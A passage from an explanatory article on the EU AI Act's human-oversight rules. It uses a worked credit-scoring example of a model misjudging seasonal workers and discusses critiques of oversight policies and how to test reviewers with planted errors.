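That would not necessarily make people worse off. Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes in 100 answers, and a careful reader catches 80 per cent of them, so 4 get through. A better model makes 2, and the reader, who now pays less attention, catches only 30 per cent. On average 1.4 get through, and even a reader who caught nothing would miss only 2. The gain disappears if people use the better model much more. With 300 answers instead of 100, the less attentive reader misses 4.2 mistakes on average. The gain can also disappear if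 people start using the model for decisions where a single mistake does more harm.

An organisation can test how attentive its readers are by adding known mistakes to the answers they check. If the readers catch 6 of 20 planted mistakes, they are probably missing most of the real ones too, unless the planted ones are harder to spot. The real ones may be harder, because a model's wrong answers are often as fluent as its right ones.

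## The European Union's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under Article 14, the people who oversee such a system must be able to detect anomalies and override its output. The article does not require anyone to test whether they can, for example by planting known mistakes among the cases they review.

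The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. If a software company sells a credit scoring model to a bank, the company is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the bank's loan reviewer is the human overseer.

### What overseers must be able to do

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a system's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, and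 stop the system.

An outlier could count as an "anomaly", a term that Article 14 doesn't define. A credit model that receives an unusual combination of values keeps running and returns a score that looks like any other, so a provider could argue that nothing anomalous has happened until borrowers start to default.

The article requires more than a person's presence. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, whose wording seems to require only that a person take part in the decision. A reviewer who approves whatever the model recommends takes part but does not provide effective oversight.

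In draft guidelines from May 2026, the Commission took the view that a high-risk system stays high-risk even when a person is involved in its decisions (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission was still consulting on them until 23 June (Lewis Silkin, *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems*, 2026).

Article 14 prescribes a specific procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. A bank does not have to have a second person check a credit score. If each person independently missed 70 per cent of the wrong matches, both would miss 49 per cent. The benefit would be smaller if they tended to miss the same ones.

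### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for credit assessment (National Law Review), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. The stated reasons are delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

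The amendment also exempts systems already on the market on those dates from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Covariate shift changes a system's inputs, not its design, so a bank that takes an older model into a new region would probably remain exempt even if the model had become much less accurate there.

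The amendment left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The requirement for high-risk systems is still stricter, because deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

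### Who supplies each step

An overseer can't learn a model's training distribution from Article 14 alone. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that accuracy. They need to include specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training data, only "when appropriate". The deployer receives these instructions and has to pass the relevant parts on to its reviewers.

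The robustness duty is broad, requiring a system to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those in its environment, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The article does not mention inputs that are correct but unlike the training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

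A deployer that controls the input data has to judge them against the system's purpose, but an overseer needs to compare them with the training data. The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires the deployer to make sure the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose". If the purpose is to score loan applicants, a bank's actual applicants are representative, however much they differ from the people in the training records.

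The table sets these duties beside the four steps.

| Step | Closest duty | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the training distribution | The provider describes the input or training data "when appropriate" (Article 13) | Whether the description covers combinations of values |
| Noticing a departure from it | Overseers must be able to detect anomalies (Article 14) | Whether anyone compares each input with the training data |
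| Judging whether it matters | The provider lists foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy (Article 13) | Circumstances that the provider did not foresee |
| Correcting by the right amount | Overseers must be able to override or reverse the output (Article 14) | What the correct output would be |

The software company must supply at least some information or means of detection for the first three steps. At the fourth and last step, overseers have the authority to change an output, but nobody has to help them work out what to change it to.

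### A credit score in a new region

Suppose a software company trains a 50-feature credit model on loans from an industrial region, where almost everyone earns a steady wage. A bank then uses it on the coast, where many people work only in the tourist season. A cook there earns 3,000 euros a month for half the year and nothing for the other half. In September, the cook applies for a loan with repayments of 600 euros a month.

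The model receives the cook's average monthly income over the past three months (3,000 euros) and total income over the past year (18,000 euros). Both figures are common in the training data, but people there who earned 18,000 a year earned about 1,500 a month, so the cook is a conditional outlier. An engineered feature, the monthly repayment divided by recent monthly income, hides the problem further. It comes to a comfortable 20 per cent, but over the whole year the repayments would take 40 per cent of the cook's income. The model puts the risk of default at 4 per cent, but the true risk is 12 per cent, which is above the bank's limit of 10 per cent.

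Even if the company's instructions gave the usual range of all 50 features, they would not reveal the problem, because both incomes are within their ranges. A careful company would add a warning about irregular incomes, but it has to do so only if seasonal work was a foreseeable circumstance. Lawyers would probably not dispute that question until the bank had lost money.

Whether the bank is complying also depends on how the company describes the model's purpose. If the instructions limit the model to the industrial region, the bank breaks the rules by using it on the coast. If they say "consumer loans" and name no region, the bank may be complying. Article 10 requires training data to reflect the geographical setting of the intended use, so the company might then be at fault, but the reviewer would not learn this from the screen.

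The reviewer sees the cook's file and an estimated risk of 4 per cent, perhaps with the few features that influenced it most. Every value passes a range check, and a stricter check would flag nearly every applicant, since almost everyone is slightly unusual on at least one of 50 features. The reviewer is most likely to catch the error if a payslip in the file mentions a seasonal contract. Similar background information helped Allegheny County's screeners catch wrong risk scores, but a loan reviewer may have only a few minutes for each file.

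Even a reviewer who reads the payslip has to decide whether the risk is nearer 8 per cent or 12. The bank could make this easier by having reviewers replace a seasonal worker's recent income with a twelfth of their yearly income and run the model again. The cook would then appear as someone with a steady 1,500 euros a month, a kind of borrower common in the model's training data. The result would still be approximate, because six months without pay are harder to manage than a low but regular wage. Article 14 allows a provider to recommend a measure like this for the deployer to carry out, but does not specifically require it.

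Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor how the system works, but outcomes arrive late. Suppose the bank makes 100 loans a month on the coast, and 8 per cent of borrowers default within a year instead of the 4 per cent the model predicted. Among the first 300 loans, the bank would expect 12 defaults and see about 24, a gap too large to attribute to chance. But it would not have the full results until 15 months after the first loan. By then it would have made 1,500 loans, and about 60 more of those borrowers would default than the model predicted.

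The results would also give no information about applicants the bank had wrongly refused. Somebody who applies just before the season starts may look much too risky, and if the bank refuses the application, it never finds out whether that person would have repaid. A bank's monitoring duty may not involve such a comparison, because under Article 26 a bank fulfils the duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

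Comparing inputs would be much faster. If yearly income is less than eight times recent monthly income for 2 per cent of the training borrowers and 30 per cent of the coastal applicants, the difference would be obvious within the first 100 applications. But somebody would have to think of calculating that ratio, or use software that compares combinations of features.

### The charge of false security

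Green (2021) argues that rules of this kind can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, a survey of 41 such policies, finds that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require, and that the policies nevertheless make faulty tools look acceptable. An agency can point to the person supervising a tool instead of defending the tool's quality. If the tool does damage, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

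The cook's loan shows how this could happen under the AI Act. The company published accurate ranges, and the bank appointed a trained reviewer who could override the score. If the cook defaults, the reviewer will be the one who approved the loan, despite having had no realistic way to see the problem.

Green's argument applies only partly to the Act. Article 14 presents oversight as a protection against the risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, so a provider can't use a human reviewer to excuse poor training data or an inaccurate model. Green's argument also relies on the claim that people can't oversee models, and the evidence for that is mixed. The apartment experiments support it, but the results from Allegheny County and the experiments on warnings are more encouraging. Overseers seem to fail mainly when they lack outside information or specific help, and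 Article 14 lets the provider decide what help is appropriate.

Gaube and colleagues offer the most developed reply. They treat oversight as something an organisation has to design, with assigned people, enough time and suitable tools, and they divide it into several layers. In the bank, the reviewer would handle individual applications, an analyst would compare the coastal applicants with the training data, and a compliance officer could insist on retraining. The bank would no longer expect the reviewer to notice everything. They accept that effective oversight may be impossible in some settings, which leaves open what an organisation should do then.

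Green answers that an agency should not adopt the tool. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public would then review this justification and approve or reject it through a democratic process. Public review suits a government agency better than a private bank, but both could be required to provide the evidence. In a policy brief on the draft Act, Walter (2023) similarly argued for relying on human overseers only where they have proved effective for the given case.

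### Standards and tests

Technical standards could turn Article 14's general wording into specific requirements. A draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to put the rules on logging, transparency and human oversight into practice, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying provisions including Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26. The standard or the guidelines could specify whether an outlier counts as an anomaly and who has to look for it.

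Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the standards should refer to current research on how people work with AI. They point out that the provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, while the deployer controls some causes of that bias, such as how the work is organised. The duty is also hard to enforce, because an authority often needs to know the right decision to prove that a reviewer relied too much on a model, and in many cases nobody knows what the right decision is.

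Even if a provider makes reviewers aware of automation bias, that may not be enough. A reviewer who knows about it has a reason to trust the model less, but still can't tell the cook's application from an ordinary one. Practice on a model's mistakes had much the same effect in the hotel-review experiment.

Some of the proposed compliance checks focus more on operators' powers than on their performance. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests confirming that an operator can take control of a system at any time, and assessing whether operators can supervise it and intervene when necessary. The bank would pass the first check if its override button worked. The second could test how well reviewers oversee the system, but only if the assessor gave them cases that called for intervention.

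*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks more specific questions about systems used in hiring, including which anomalies must be reported to overseers and how. These questions imply that someone other than the overseer will find at least some of the anomalies. If a standard were based on the same assumption, the provider might have to supply an out-of-distribution detector, and the buyer would then need to know how many outliers it misses and how many of its alerts are false.

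A test of the reviewers would have to count the correct decisions they overturn as well as the errors they catch. Suppose the model makes the wrong decision on 80 of 1,000 test applications. The reviewers reverse 60 of these, or 75 per cent, but also reverse 100 correct decisions. The bank ends up with 120 wrong decisions instead of 80, yet an assessor who looked only at the errors caught would approve the arrangement. Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction between detecting errors and "synergy", in which people and the model together do better than either alone.

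The test should include applicants like the cook, with ordinary values in unusual combinations, and other unusual applicants whom the model scores correctly. It also needs to be fairly large. If reviewers caught 12 of 40 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent, and the bank would have to test them on many more errors to know whether a new warning or procedure had improved that rate.
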